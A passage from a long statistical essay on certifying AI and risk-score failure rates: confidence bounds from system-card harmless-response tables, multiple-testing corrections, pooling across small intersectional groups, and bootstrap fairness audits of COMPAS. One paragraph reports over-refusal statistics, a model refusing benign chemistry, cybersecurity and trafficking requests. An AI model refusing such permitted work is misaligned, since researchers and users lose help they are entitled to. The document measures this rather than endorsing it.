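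For groups listed in advance, the tester can reverse the bets and certify each group separately. With a limit of 0.1%, the tester could bet on a rate of 0.01%, so each safe answer multiplies the score by about 1.0009 and each failure divides it by 10. A group with no failures reaches a score of 20 after 3,327 prompts, about 11% more than the 2,995 of a fixed test. With one failure, it needs about 5,900 prompts, compared with about 4,750 for a fixed test that allows one failure. Unlike with a fixed test, the tester can look at the results after every prompt and move the remaining prompts to the groups that need them. Certifying twelve groups separately with the Bonferroni correction raises the required score from 20 to 240, which takes 6,087 prompts without a failure, compared with 5,478 for a fixed test with the same correction. A tester who claims only that all twelve pass can keep the required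 score at 20.

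## Category tables in AI developers' system cards

AI developers also test their models on their own prompts and report the results in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, risks and testing. A card usually includes tables of how often the model responded safely to harmful requests. Readers can calculate the same kinds of bounds from these tables as from a public test suite, if they can work out how many prompts each cell is based on.

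### What the tables cover

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a *harmless response rate*, the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmless response. The failure rate is 100% minus this rate. Anthropic separately reports how often a model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which is a different kind of failure.

The results also differ by setting. One Anthropic card has separate results for single harmful requests, single benign requests and whole conversations. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 both with the standing instructions that its claude.ai app adds and without them, as software developers use it. The tests in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* are in English only because, Anthropic says, the evaluation was abridged.

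Anthropic mostly uses these results to compare a new model with an older one. It describes Opus 5 as performing comparably to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 as "broadly comparable" to Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also lists the exceptions. The model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations it improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. As an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

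A comparison with an older model does not show whether a new model's failure rate is below some limit, because the older model's rate may already have been above it.

### Working back from a margin of error

The card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives three harmless response rates, each with a margin: 98.76% (± 0.29%) overall, 98.45% (± 0.46%) with standard thinking and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The rate and the margin together are enough to estimate the number of prompts. If the margin is the usual 95% one, then for a failure rate r on n independent prompts

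margin = 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n)

Solving for n gives about 2,770 prompts with standard thinking and 2,760 with extended thinking. The number of failures must be whole, which narrows the estimates further. If both settings had the same number of prompts, about 2,775 prompts with 43 and 26 failures reproduce all three rates and margins. If the margin is instead one standard error, n is about 720, but then no single number of prompts reproduces the results for both settings.

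| Setting | Failure rate | Implied failures | 95% upper bound, alone | Upper bound, both settings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard thinking | 1.55% | 43 of 2,775 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Extended thinking | 0.94% | 26 of 2,775 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Overall | 1.24% | 69 of 5,550 | 1.5% | |

This reconstruction assumes one response per prompt and a plain percentage. If Anthropic sampled several responses or averaged over policy areas, the counts would differ.

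The overall margin of 0.29 is also probably too small. It equals the margin for two independent sets of prompts, which is half of √(0.46² + 0.36²). If Anthropic gave the model the same prompts in both settings, a prompt that causes a failure in one setting is more likely to cause a failure in the other, and the margin could be as large as 0.41.

With only two cells, the Bonferroni correction hardly matters, and the weaker cell is close to the overall figure. Splitting the results by policy area would change much more. Suppose the 2,775 prompts were divided equally among fifteen areas, with 185 in each. The upper bound on the failure rate for an area with no failures would be 1.6% on its own, and 3.4% if the bounds for all fifteen areas in both settings had to hold together. All 43 failures with standard thinking could also be in one area, which would then have a failure rate of 23%, while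 the overall harmless response rate would still be 98.76%.

### Tables with percentages alone

Readers can conclude much less from a score when the card gives no margin of error or number of prompts. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's card for that model, the blogger thezvi compares three scores on one test: 97.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 96.3% for GPT-5.5. He considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test and objects that OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what the test measures.

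If the score is a plain percentage of prompts passed, 99.8% means the test had at least 400 prompts, because even one failure in a smaller test would round to a lower score. The upper bound on GPT-5.4's failure rate is therefore at most about 1.2%. If the prompts are independent, the drop to 96.3% is also too large to be chance in a test of that size. But the 0.8-percentage-point difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 would exceed its 95% margin of error only with about 3,800 prompts or more for each model, so a reader can't tell from the percentages whether GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-5.2 on this test.

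A group's failure rate can be at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of the prompts, and this limit holds for measured rates even when the number of prompts is unknown. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports a harmless response rate of 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and calls the test saturated. With fifteen equal policy areas, one area could still have a failure rate of 3.3%. The post also reports that the model refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. These refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. If those were three of fifteen equal areas and accounted for all the refusals, the model refused about 1.2% of benign requests in them, which is the more relevant rate for a chemist or a security researcher.

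### Nine disclosures and a reporting template

Kaur, whose audit of eight public test suites appeared earlier, also did a preliminary review of nine developer documents: OpenAI's for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's for Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 4, Google's for Gemini and Gemini 1.5, and Meta's for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Kaur looked for binary harm rates, which count each response as either harmful or not. Only one result in the nine documents came with exact numbers of both failures and cases, and none came with information about how strongly cases depend on each other. The newest document is from May 2025, so the review doesn't cover the cards of 2026.

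Kaur uses the Claude 2 card to show why the second omission matters. For four of the 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt, 1,640 in all. Kaur points out that readers can't calculate the failure rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. It does report that about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were bad.

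An upper bound is still possible if Anthropic counted a prompt as a failure when any of its five responses was harmful. The chance that a randomly chosen response is harmful is no greater than the chance that at least one of the five is, so the one-sided upper bound of 2.8% per prompt also holds per response. This bound may be much too high, since the four failed prompts would have produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

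To prevent such puzzles, Kaur proposes a template that developers would fill in for each harm category and each model before they use a clean result as evidence of safety. Its entries include:

- the number of cases and the number of failures, with the exact confidence interval for them
- a second interval that models the dependence between prompts, if the prompts are related
- for harms that are probably too rare for any feasible test, a statement that clean results can't certify the category, and the other evidence the developer relies on

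Kaur also asks for the unit of analysis (prompt or response) and either the effective sample size or the correlation within clusters. For Opus 4.1 with standard thinking, the first entry would be 43 failures in about 2,775 prompts, with an interval of 1.12% to 2.08%. Developers already have most of this information when they run a test, so filling in the template would take little extra work. It would also make embarrassing results easier to find, which may be one reason few developers publish such numbers.

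Kaur also recommends that developers commit in advance to the harm categories, the smallest rate they want to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's November 2026 card, asking what results on the biology and cybersecurity tests would have changed Anthropic's mind. The same question applies to category tables, because a harmless response rate of 97% can't be judged a pass or a fail unless someone has set a limit.

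### How many statements a card makes

A hypothetical system card that covers fifteen policy areas in five languages, with single requests and with conversations, and with and without the app's standing instructions, has 300 cells. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rates in all the cells are simultaneously below 1%, a developer would need to run 866 prompts in each cell without a failure, or about 260,000 in total. Without the correction for testing many cells, it would still need 299 per cell. This example is modest, and real cards can have more dimensions.

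Comparisons with the previous model have the same problem. Suppose a developer compares two models in fifteen areas, for both single requests and conversations. If nothing has changed and each of the 30 comparisons independently has a 2.5% chance of showing a false decline, at least one will do so 53% of the time. Some of the declines Anthropic reports for Opus 5.5 could be false. Holm's procedure would help separate these from real declines, but it needs a p-value for every comparison, not only those mentioned in a summary.

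A difference within the margin of error isn't evidence that two models are equally safe. With 185 prompts per area, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3% is typically within the margin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a developer needs about 2,300 prompts in that area for each model. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's but within the margin of error, so the model may or may not have gotten worse.

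Small increases in the failure rate can also add up. If each release's rate is 0.3 percentage points higher than the last, each comparison may look like noise, but after ten releases the rate is three points higher. Developers can guard against this by comparing each model with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor.

### When categories and prompts change

Anthropic also changes its tests between releases and gives sensible reasons. For Opus 4.1, it added policy areas and replaced a small subset of prompts to keep up with its changing policies. For Sonnet 5, in June 2026, it updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance because threats and attackers' behaviour had changed.

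*Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two categories about the sexual abuse of children. The model's overall harmless response rate was 97.84%, about 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6's.

If Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on the same prompts, that drop reflects a difference between the models. If it didn't, the new category could explain the drop. If that category had one fifteenth of the prompts, a failure rate of about 22% there would explain the whole drop with no change anywhere else. Splitting a category in two also roughly doubles the zero-failure bound for each half, as in the earlier example with 24 groups.

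Keeping the prompts the same makes comparisons more precise, because both models face requests of the same difficulty, but it can invalidate the bounds. Suppose a model fails on ten of 1,000 prompts, and further training makes those ten responses safe but changes nothing else. The next card would show no failures and a bound of 0.30%, while the failure rate on new prompts would still be about 1%. Anthropic hasn't said that it trains on its test prompts, but it can adapt a model to them indirectly by choosing between versions based on their test results.

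Scores also depend on the grading standard. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, thezvi sees noticeable slippage on some measures but suspects that the model is often right and the standard wrong. If so, a falling score could mean better judgement about borderline requests. Readers would need a sample of the responses to check this.

### An error budget for successive releases

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *RUBRICWORLD* with language models that grade student essays. Their program repeatedly edits the grading instructions. It accepts an edit only if exact bounds show that the edit fixes at least 80% of the errors it targets and, at each boundary between two scores, spoils at most 8% of the decisions that were correct. Scores from 1 to 6 have five boundaries, so each edit needs six bounds, one for the errors fixed and five for the decisions spoiled. The program divides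 the edit's error probability equally among these bounds. If the total is 5%, each bound gets 0.83%, and each boundary needs at least 58 previously correct decisions, even if the edit spoils none of them.

When a sample is too small to satisfy a bound even in the best case, Pu and colleagues mark the edit as unsupported instead of rejected. System cards could use the same label for cells with too few prompts. Pu and colleagues use answers in each round that no earlier round has used, but their guarantee covers only one edit. They note that a guarantee for all rounds would also require dividing the error probability over the rounds.

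The same applies to releases. Anthropic published cards for Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the next release to 9 November. That is one release about every 33 days, or about eleven a year. If each card had a 5% chance of containing a false bound, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false bound in a year would be about 43%.

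The earlier rule for repeated tests, which halves the share each time, works for any number of releases but soon becomes strict. A slower schedule gives release t the share

α_t = 5% / (t(t + 1))

Since 1/(t(t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), the shares of the first n releases add up to 5% · (1 − 1/(n + 1)). That total approaches 5% as n grows but never exceeds it. The table gives the number of failure-free prompts each cell needs to show a failure rate below 1% when the bounds for all 30 cells in a card must hold at once.

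| Release | Full 5% for every release | Share halved each time | Share of 5%/(t(t + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 637 | 706 | 706 |
| 2 | 637 | 775 | 815 |
| 5 | 637 | 982 | 975 |
| 11 | 637 | 1,396 | 1,123 |
| 22 | 637 | 2,154 | 1,257 |

A developer that plans exactly eleven releases can give each an equal share, which takes 876 prompts per cell.

Whether a developer needs to divide the error probability over releases depends on the claim. A customer choosing a model cares only about that model, so its card can use the full 5%. The division is needed if a developer wants to claim that none of its models has ever exceeded 1% in any category, or if a regulator wants to rely on every card in a series. Under the slower schedule, after two years of monthly releases, each cell needs less than twice as many prompts as it would without the division.

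New prompts are the larger expense, because every release needs a set that hasn't influenced the model. At release 11, the slower schedule takes about 34,000 new prompts for the 30 cells. A developer could keep a fixed set for comparing models and draw a fresh one for the bounds. MLCommons similarly keeps a secret set in addition to the one developers practise on.

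## Small intersecting groups: estimating a rate by pooling data across groups

Each further split of a system card's results leaves fewer prompts per cell, and tests of systems used on people run out of cases even sooner. These tests often define groups by crossing attributes such as age, sex and ethnicity. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) describe a sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes from American hospital records. It contained 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80. Crossing four categories of race or ethnicity, four age brackets and two sexes gave 32 groups, of which eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

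If a system makes no errors on six patients, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 39%. Testers often leave out groups this small or merge them into a category like "other", and either choice can hide a group that the system serves badly. They can instead *pool* the data, estimating each group's rate partly from the other groups' results. Pooled estimates are usually more accurate on average, but the intervals around them can be badly wrong for a group that is unlike the rest.

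### Shrinkage

A *hierarchical model* treats each group's true failure rate as a draw from a common distribution. The tester estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from all the groups together. For counts of failures, the usual choice is a beta distribution with centre μ and strength ν, where a larger ν means that the groups differ less. The estimate for a group with k failures in n cases is then

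(k + μν)/(n + ν)

This is the rate the group would have if the tester added ν imaginary cases that failed at the rate μ. Suppose μ is 5% and ν is 20, so each group gains 20 imaginary cases, one of them a failure. A group with no failures in 20 real cases rises from 0% to 1/40, or 2.5%. A group with three failures in 20 falls from 15% to 4/40, or 10%. Statisticians call this pull towards μ *shrinkage*. It weakens as a group grows, so a group with 30 failures in 200 cases falls only from 15% to 14.1%.

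Pulling small groups' estimates toward the pooled rate is sensible because extreme results in small groups are often luck. If 32 groups all had a true failure rate of 5% and 20 cases each, there would be a 92% chance that at least one group would show three or more failures.

The same idea works for other measures. Herlihy and colleagues derive a version that gives the group's own average the weight τ²/(τ² + σ²) and the centre the rest, where τ² is the variance of the true values across groups and σ² is the sampling variance of this group's average. Small groups have a large σ², so their own averages get less weight.

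### Sharing by attribute

Shrinking every group towards one centre ignores the fact that some groups have more in common than others. An older Hispanic woman shares her age bracket, sex and ethnicity with patients in many other groups. Herlihy and colleagues therefore describe each group's value as a sum:

estimate = baseline + effect of race + effect of age + effect of sex + effect of this group alone

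The sum can also include explanatory features, such as the group's average number of earlier hospital stays. In the diabetes example this makes 42 effects for the attributes and groups, plus seven for explanatory features. To fit them, Herlihy and colleagues use a method called the lasso, which minimises

(sum over groups of (estimate − plain average)²/σ²) + λ · (sum of the absolute sizes of the effects)

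The first part keeps the estimates close to the plain averages, especially in large groups, where σ² is small. The second part penalizes every effect. If λ is zero, the estimates are the plain averages, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest. A small group gets an effect of its own only if its results are extreme enough to outweigh the penalty.

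They tested the method on a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the program's performance on nearly 74,000 admissions as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from those admissions. The pooled estimates were much closer to the truth than the plain averages, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Shrinkage towards a single centre did about as well. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Because an interval's width depends on the square root of the number of cases, a 20% cut is equivalent to having about 56% more cases, which is useful but still leaves a tiny group with a small effective sample.

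*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar sum but also pools results across customers. Companies that use the same AI model can share their group averages and group sizes without sharing individual data. Adding results from even one other customer made the estimates more accurate. Pooling across customers seems safer than pooling across different groups, as long as the customers' populations are similar.

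The sum can underestimate a group's rate when that rate is much higher than its attributes suggest. For Face++ in *Gender Shades*, adding the separate effects of sex and skin type predicts an error rate of 5.9% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.5%. With 271 portraits, the effect for that group alone would correct most of this gap, but with six it might not.

### Modelling the scores

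Many prediction programs give each person a score and compare it with a threshold. A plain failure rate uses only which side of the threshold each score fell on. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) use the scores themselves in *Model-based metrics*. They fit an *evaluation model*, in which a person's score follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on sex, race, age, the true outcome and health measurements such as blood pressure. All groups share these effects. They then simulate many scores from the fitted model and use them to compute each group's error rates.

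This method can give a useful estimate even for a group with no observed errors. If 20 healthy people in a group all have scores below the threshold, the observed false positive rate is zero. But if the model estimates that their average score is two standard deviations below the threshold, the estimated rate is 2.3%. The method doesn't apply to systems that only give a right or wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues tested pooling on simulated and real data. They simulated five million people from US health survey statistics, along with six programs that score the risk of heart disease, and drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000. They also drew samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients. In all six simulations, at least one evaluation model gave more accurate estimates than the plain method, and the gain was largest for small groups.

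But the tester has to find out which evaluation model that is. When the program's scores depended on combinations of attributes, such as age with race, a simple additive model was much less accurate than the plain method on one measure, even for some of the larger groups. Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the evaluation model predicts scores it wasn't fitted to, and using the plain estimate if it does badly. In Herlihy and colleagues' comparison on diabetes data, model-based metrics were also less accurate than the other pooled estimates, and their intervals missed the true value too often.

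### Ninety-five percent on average

*Coverage* is the probability that an interval contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage for every group, whatever its rate, but a pooled interval generally has 95% coverage only on average over the groups.

In the earlier example, where the hierarchical model has a centre of 5% and a strength of 20, the 95% upper bound for a group of 20 equals the exact bound for the same number of failures in 39 cases. This is like seeing 19 more cases without a failure. With no failures, the bound is 7.4%, compared with an exact bound of 13.9% from the group's 20 cases alone. The table shows how the estimate and the bound vary with the true rate for groups of 20. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

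| True failure rate | Typical error, plain rate | Typical error, pooled estimate | Chance the exact bound is too low | Chance the pooled bound is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.7 | 4.2 | 0% | 12% |
| 20% | 8.9 | 8.7 | 1% | 41% |
| 30% | 10.2 | 13.5 | 4% | 61% |

If the groups' rates follow the beta distribution, the pooled bound is too low 5% of the time on average, as intended. Only about 1.4% of groups have rates above 20%, so they hardly affect the average, but they matter most to someone looking for the worst group. Among 32 groups from this distribution, the worst typically has a rate of about 18%, and its bound is too low about one time in four.

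Pooled bounds also invalidate the all-must-pass test. With a limit of 20%, a group whose true failure rate is exactly 20% would pass 41% of the time, when it should pass at most 5% of the time.

Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, give a formula for the coverage of a two-sided pooled interval when the data are normally distributed. If a group's true value is a distance d from the centre, the coverage is

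Φ(σd/τ² + 1.96·√(1 + σ²/τ²)) − Φ(σd/τ² − 1.96·√(1 + σ²/τ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When σ equals τ, the coverage is 99% for a group at the centre, 78% for a group two standard deviations (2τ) away and 41% at three. For a group with a quarter as many cases, σ doubles, and the last two figures fall to 65% and 5%. As Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, points out, the coverage can approach zero for outlying groups, which are likely to be the ones of highest concern. His examples are students with low test-taking ability and counties with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas.

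Experiments rarely show this because they usually report coverage averaged over groups. Herlihy and colleagues found average coverage close to the stated level, but if 31 groups had 98% coverage and one had none, the average would still be 95%. In their other experiment, on speech recognition, commercial systems made the most errors on Black men and the fewest on white women, and pooling pulled the estimates for both groups towards the mean. The pull was stronger when the 105 speakers, rather than the 4,282 recordings, were treated as the independent cases.

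Even average coverage across groups can fall short of the stated level, because testers have to estimate the centre and spread from the data and simple intervals ignore the error in those estimates. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) reviews a simulation with 30 areas in which such intervals contained the true value too rarely, and much too rarely when shrinkage was strong. In Miller and colleagues' diabetes data, 95% intervals for the false positive rate contained the true value only 13% to 53% of the time, depending on the evaluation model. Miller and colleagues call their method slightly overconfident, which seems inconsistent with these figures. The plain method also did poorly, at 58%, probably because its intervals came from resampling the data. If a group has no false positives, no resample has any either, so the interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does.

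### Borrowing that keeps the guarantee

Testers can use other groups' data and still keep 95% coverage for each group. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (2016) proposes such intervals, and Burris and Hoff extend them to groups with known characteristics, such as neighbouring counties.

An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The new intervals divide the 5% unevenly, using the other groups' data to decide which end should get more. The two shares still add up to 5% at every possible true value, so if the group is nothing like the others, the interval gets wider but its coverage is still 95%. In Hoff's example, a survey of radon in 916 homes across 82 Minnesota counties, the ordinary intervals were wider than the new ones in 77 counties and 30% wider on average.

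This trick doesn't help with upper bounds, which are one-sided. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem on hypothesis tests, implies that data from other, independent groups can't improve a single group's upper bound if the bound has to hold whatever the rates are, except for the small amount of slack in exact bounds. A tester who wants to certify a group therefore needs enough cases from that group.

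### Hierarchical models for language models

Questions for language models also fall into many small topics. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues estimated the accuracy of four small models on each topic by combining the topic's plain average with a prediction from other topics. This reduced mean squared error by about 30% compared with plain averages and made the intervals about 20% narrower. Coverage of the 95% intervals, averaged over topics, was mostly 90% or more. The plain average was more accurate on one set of text-generation tasks.

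*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the beta model from the shrinkage example. Subdomains within a domain share a centre and strength, and no data is pooled across domains. This limits the error when one domain is unlike the rest, but the estimate for a bad subdomain still moves towards those of the other subdomains in its domain.

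*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) considers two models with identical accuracy on two large tasks. On a third task, which has only about a hundred questions, their true accuracies are 52.5% and 50%. The better model would score lower on that task more than a third of the time. A hierarchical statistical model reduces this noise, but it also shrinks the only real difference between the two models.

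Pooling is a better fit for *DEPART* (2026), which covers many combinations of model, benchmark and language, with only one trial for many language-benchmark pairs. The paper aims to find out how much of the variation in accuracy comes from the language itself and how much from its combination with a particular model or benchmark. That depends on the spread across all groups, which a hierarchical model estimates directly.

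*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices attempted five tasks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The trial's analysts fitted models that treat the tasks separately and models that pool them, then chose a pooled one by cross-validation. Cross-validation favours models that predict well on average, and such a model could still understate the language model's effect if it were dangerously helpful on just one task. It therefore makes sense to report the separate results as well.

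### Ranking, planning and certifying

Pooled estimates are good enough for deciding which groups to look at first. Ranking by plain rates tends to put small groups at the top and bottom, because their rates are the noisiest. In the beta example, a group with three failures in 20 cases (15%) ranks above one with 24 in 200 (12%). After pooling, their estimates are 10% and 11.4%, so the larger group comes first. The smaller group may still have the higher true rate, so a tester shouldn't drop it from the list.

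Pooled estimates also help in planning the next test. A tester who divides prompts in proportion to variance needs an estimate above zero for every group, and pooling provides one. With the pooled estimates of 2.5% and 10%, the group with three failures in 20 gets about 3.7 times as many new prompts as the group with no failures.

Certifying small groups takes more cases from those groups. To show that all 32 diabetes groups have failure rates below 5%, with simultaneous bounds, a tester needs 126 cases from each group, with no failures. The total is 4,032 patients, fewer than the 5,000 in the sample. But a random sample would need about 105,000 patients to include 126 Hispanic women over 80, so the tester would have to recruit specifically from that group.

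## A court risk score audited over dozens of groups

Someone auditing a court's risk score has only the records of past defendants, and can't recruit more cases from a small group as other testers sometimes can. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand defendants, along with records of who reoffended within two years. It found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than it did white defendants.

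In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) used ProPublica's data on 6,781 defendants to show how to audit many groups at once. The groups combine race, sex and age bracket, and range from broad (women) to narrow (white women under 25). The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. The calculations below use 48.

Cherian and Candès count a score of 5 or more as a high-risk label and measure failure in two ways. The *false positive rate* is the share labelled high-risk among people who did not reoffend. The *positive predictive value* is the share who reoffended among people labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, responded to ProPublica by citing the second measure, on which the program did not do worse for Black defendants.

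Both sides can be right if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another. In both groups the program labels 60% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60% of its high-risk labels are right. The first group then has 300 correct high-risk labels and 200 wrong ones, so its false positive rate is 200/500, or 40%. The second has 180 correct and 120 wrong, so its rate is 120/700, or 17%.

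### Two tasks with two kinds of error control

Cherian and Candès use a group's *disparity*, which is its failure rate minus a target such as the average for all defendants. If the target is zero, the disparity equals the failure rate. The auditor certifies a group by showing that its disparity is within a limit, and flags a group by showing that its disparity is beyond a limit.

Cherian and Candès control the family-wise error rate for certificates, so with high probability no certificate is false. For flags, they control only the false discovery rate.

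The auditor may also be unable to either flag or certify a group. Suppose the average false positive rate is 30% and the limit is 35%. In a group with 40 people who did not reoffend, the program labelled 16 of them (40%) high-risk. The p-value against the limit is about 0.3, so the auditor can't flag the group. The 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 54%, above the 35% limit, so the auditor can't certify it either.

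### The bootstrap, step by step

Dividing the error probability among 48 groups would work, but Cherian and Candès use the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result varies by drawing new samples from the data themselves. Let p be a group's share of the cases and σ the standard deviation of the outcome over all cases. The procedure for simultaneous bounds is:

1. Compute every group's share and observed disparity.
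2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some defendants appear several times and others not at all.
3. For each group, subtract the observed disparity from the disparity in the new sample. Multiply the difference by the group's share in both samples and divide by a scale s, which is σ·p^(3/2) for groups above a minimum share.
4. Record the largest of these scaled deviations over all groups.
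5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (500 in the paper's simulations), and let t be the value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.
6. Give each group the bound: observed disparity plus t·s/p². (For a lower bound, subtract instead.)

If the maximum deviation is at most t, every group's deviation is at most t, so all the bounds hold at once. The target is also estimated from the data, and the procedure recomputes it in every new sample, so the bounds account for its error too.

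Without scaling, the maximum in step 4 would almost always come from one of the smallest groups. A group of three people is missing from about 5% of the new samples, and in the others its rate can range from 0% to 100%. Every group would then get the same huge margin, including those with thousands of cases.

Multiplying by the shares in step 3 limits the influence of tiny groups, but on its own it overcorrects. The margin becomes t/p², so a group with 1% of the cases gets a margin 625 times as wide as a group with 25%. It should be only 5 times as wide, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Dividing by s fixes this by making the margin t·σ·p^(3/2)/p², which is t·σ/√p. Below the minimum share, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% (68 people in this audit), s stops shrinking and the margins grow faster. A group with a quarter of the minimum share gets a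 margin 16 times as wide as a group at the minimum, instead of twice as wide.

The scale uses the same σ for every group. Cherian and Candès recommend this because estimating each group's own standard deviation can make the bounds less reliable in small samples. The bounds stay valid in large samples because t comes from the actual maxima, but they are wider than necessary for groups with low failure rates. If the overall rate is 30% and one group's rate is 2%, that group's margin is about three times as wide as it would be with the group's own standard deviation.

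### Why overlapping groups need a smaller correction

A 23-year-old Black man belongs to the groups of men, Black defendants, people under 25 and every combination of the three. If the sample happens to contain unusually many wrong labels for such men, all these groups look worse at once. The union bound adds up the probabilities of error in each group's estimate as if those errors never coincided. The bootstrap records only the largest deviation across the groups in each new sample, so errors that occur together count once.

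The gain over Bonferroni depends on how much the groups overlap. If nine groups are defined by nine unrelated yes/no attributes, each true of half the people, any two groups share half their members. Bonferroni uses a margin of 2.54 standard errors for each group's upper bound, but 2.42 is enough for all nine bounds to hold at once 95% of the time. The smaller margin tightens the bounds about as much as 10% more cases would.

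Bonferroni becomes more conservative when groups share nearly all their cases. In another example, Cherian and Candès bound a program's performance on 1,275 intervals of a single variable, many of which differ from their neighbours by only a few cases. Bonferroni would treat these as 1,275 separate chances of error.

### How often the bounds are wrong

The guarantee is for large samples, whereas the exact binomial bounds hold at any sample size. Cherian and Candès tested it with simulated data in which the groups are intervals of a variable and the failure measure is squared prediction error. They set the error probability at 10% and ran 200 trials at each sample size. The first row comes from a yes/no version of the certificate, in a simulation where every group is at or slightly above the limit, so any certificate is false. The other rows come from the simultaneous bounds, in a simulation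 where some groups are good.

| | 100 cases | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false certificate | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| At least one wrong bound | 16% | 19% | 15.5% | 11.5% | 12% |
| Good groups that the bounds certify | 15% | 27% | 43% | 61% | 74% |

With 200 trials, error rates within about four points of 10% are consistent with the stated level. Most of the error rates at 400 cases or fewer are too high, and at 200 cases the bounds were wrong almost twice as often as they should be. Power is also low in small samples, and it depends on how far the good groups are from the limit. In a third simulation, where the limit was 90% accuracy and the good groups were barely above it, the bounds certified 5.5% of them with 1,600 cases.

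In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared methods more broadly on tests of AI systems with fewer than 100 cases. Most bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. When two systems were scored right or wrong on the same cases, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage for the difference between them, even with 100 cases. One variant worked for other kinds of scores, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases, and many groups can be that small in an audit with dozens of groups.

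The bootstrap is also no use when the test data contain no failures, because the resampled data can't contain any either. In the 12,000-prompt example, it would give all twelve groups an upper bound of 0%. Cherian and Candès rule this case out by assuming that the outcome varies in at least one group. Their method is much better suited to error rates in the tens of percent, like those of COMPAS, than to the rare failures of a safety test.

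### Reweighting instead of resampling

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a given disparity is plausible by reweighting the existing cases instead of drawing new samples. They start with equal weights and measure how far the weights must move before the weighted data show exactly that disparity. They reject the disparity if the required shift exceeds a cut-off. For large samples, they can calculate the cut-off from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group, so no simulation is necessary.

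In their tests on 2,000 to 8,000 cases with a stated level of 95%, this method covered the true values 93.7% to 95.5% of the time, and the bootstrap did so 89.4% to 93.3% of the time. The bootstrap's shortfall didn't shrink as samples grew, so small samples can't explain it. Tang and colleagues say they used the first algorithm in Cherian and Candès's paper for the bootstrap, which computes a one-sided margin. A one-sided 95% margin used on both sides covers about 90%, so the comparison may be unfair to the bootstrap.

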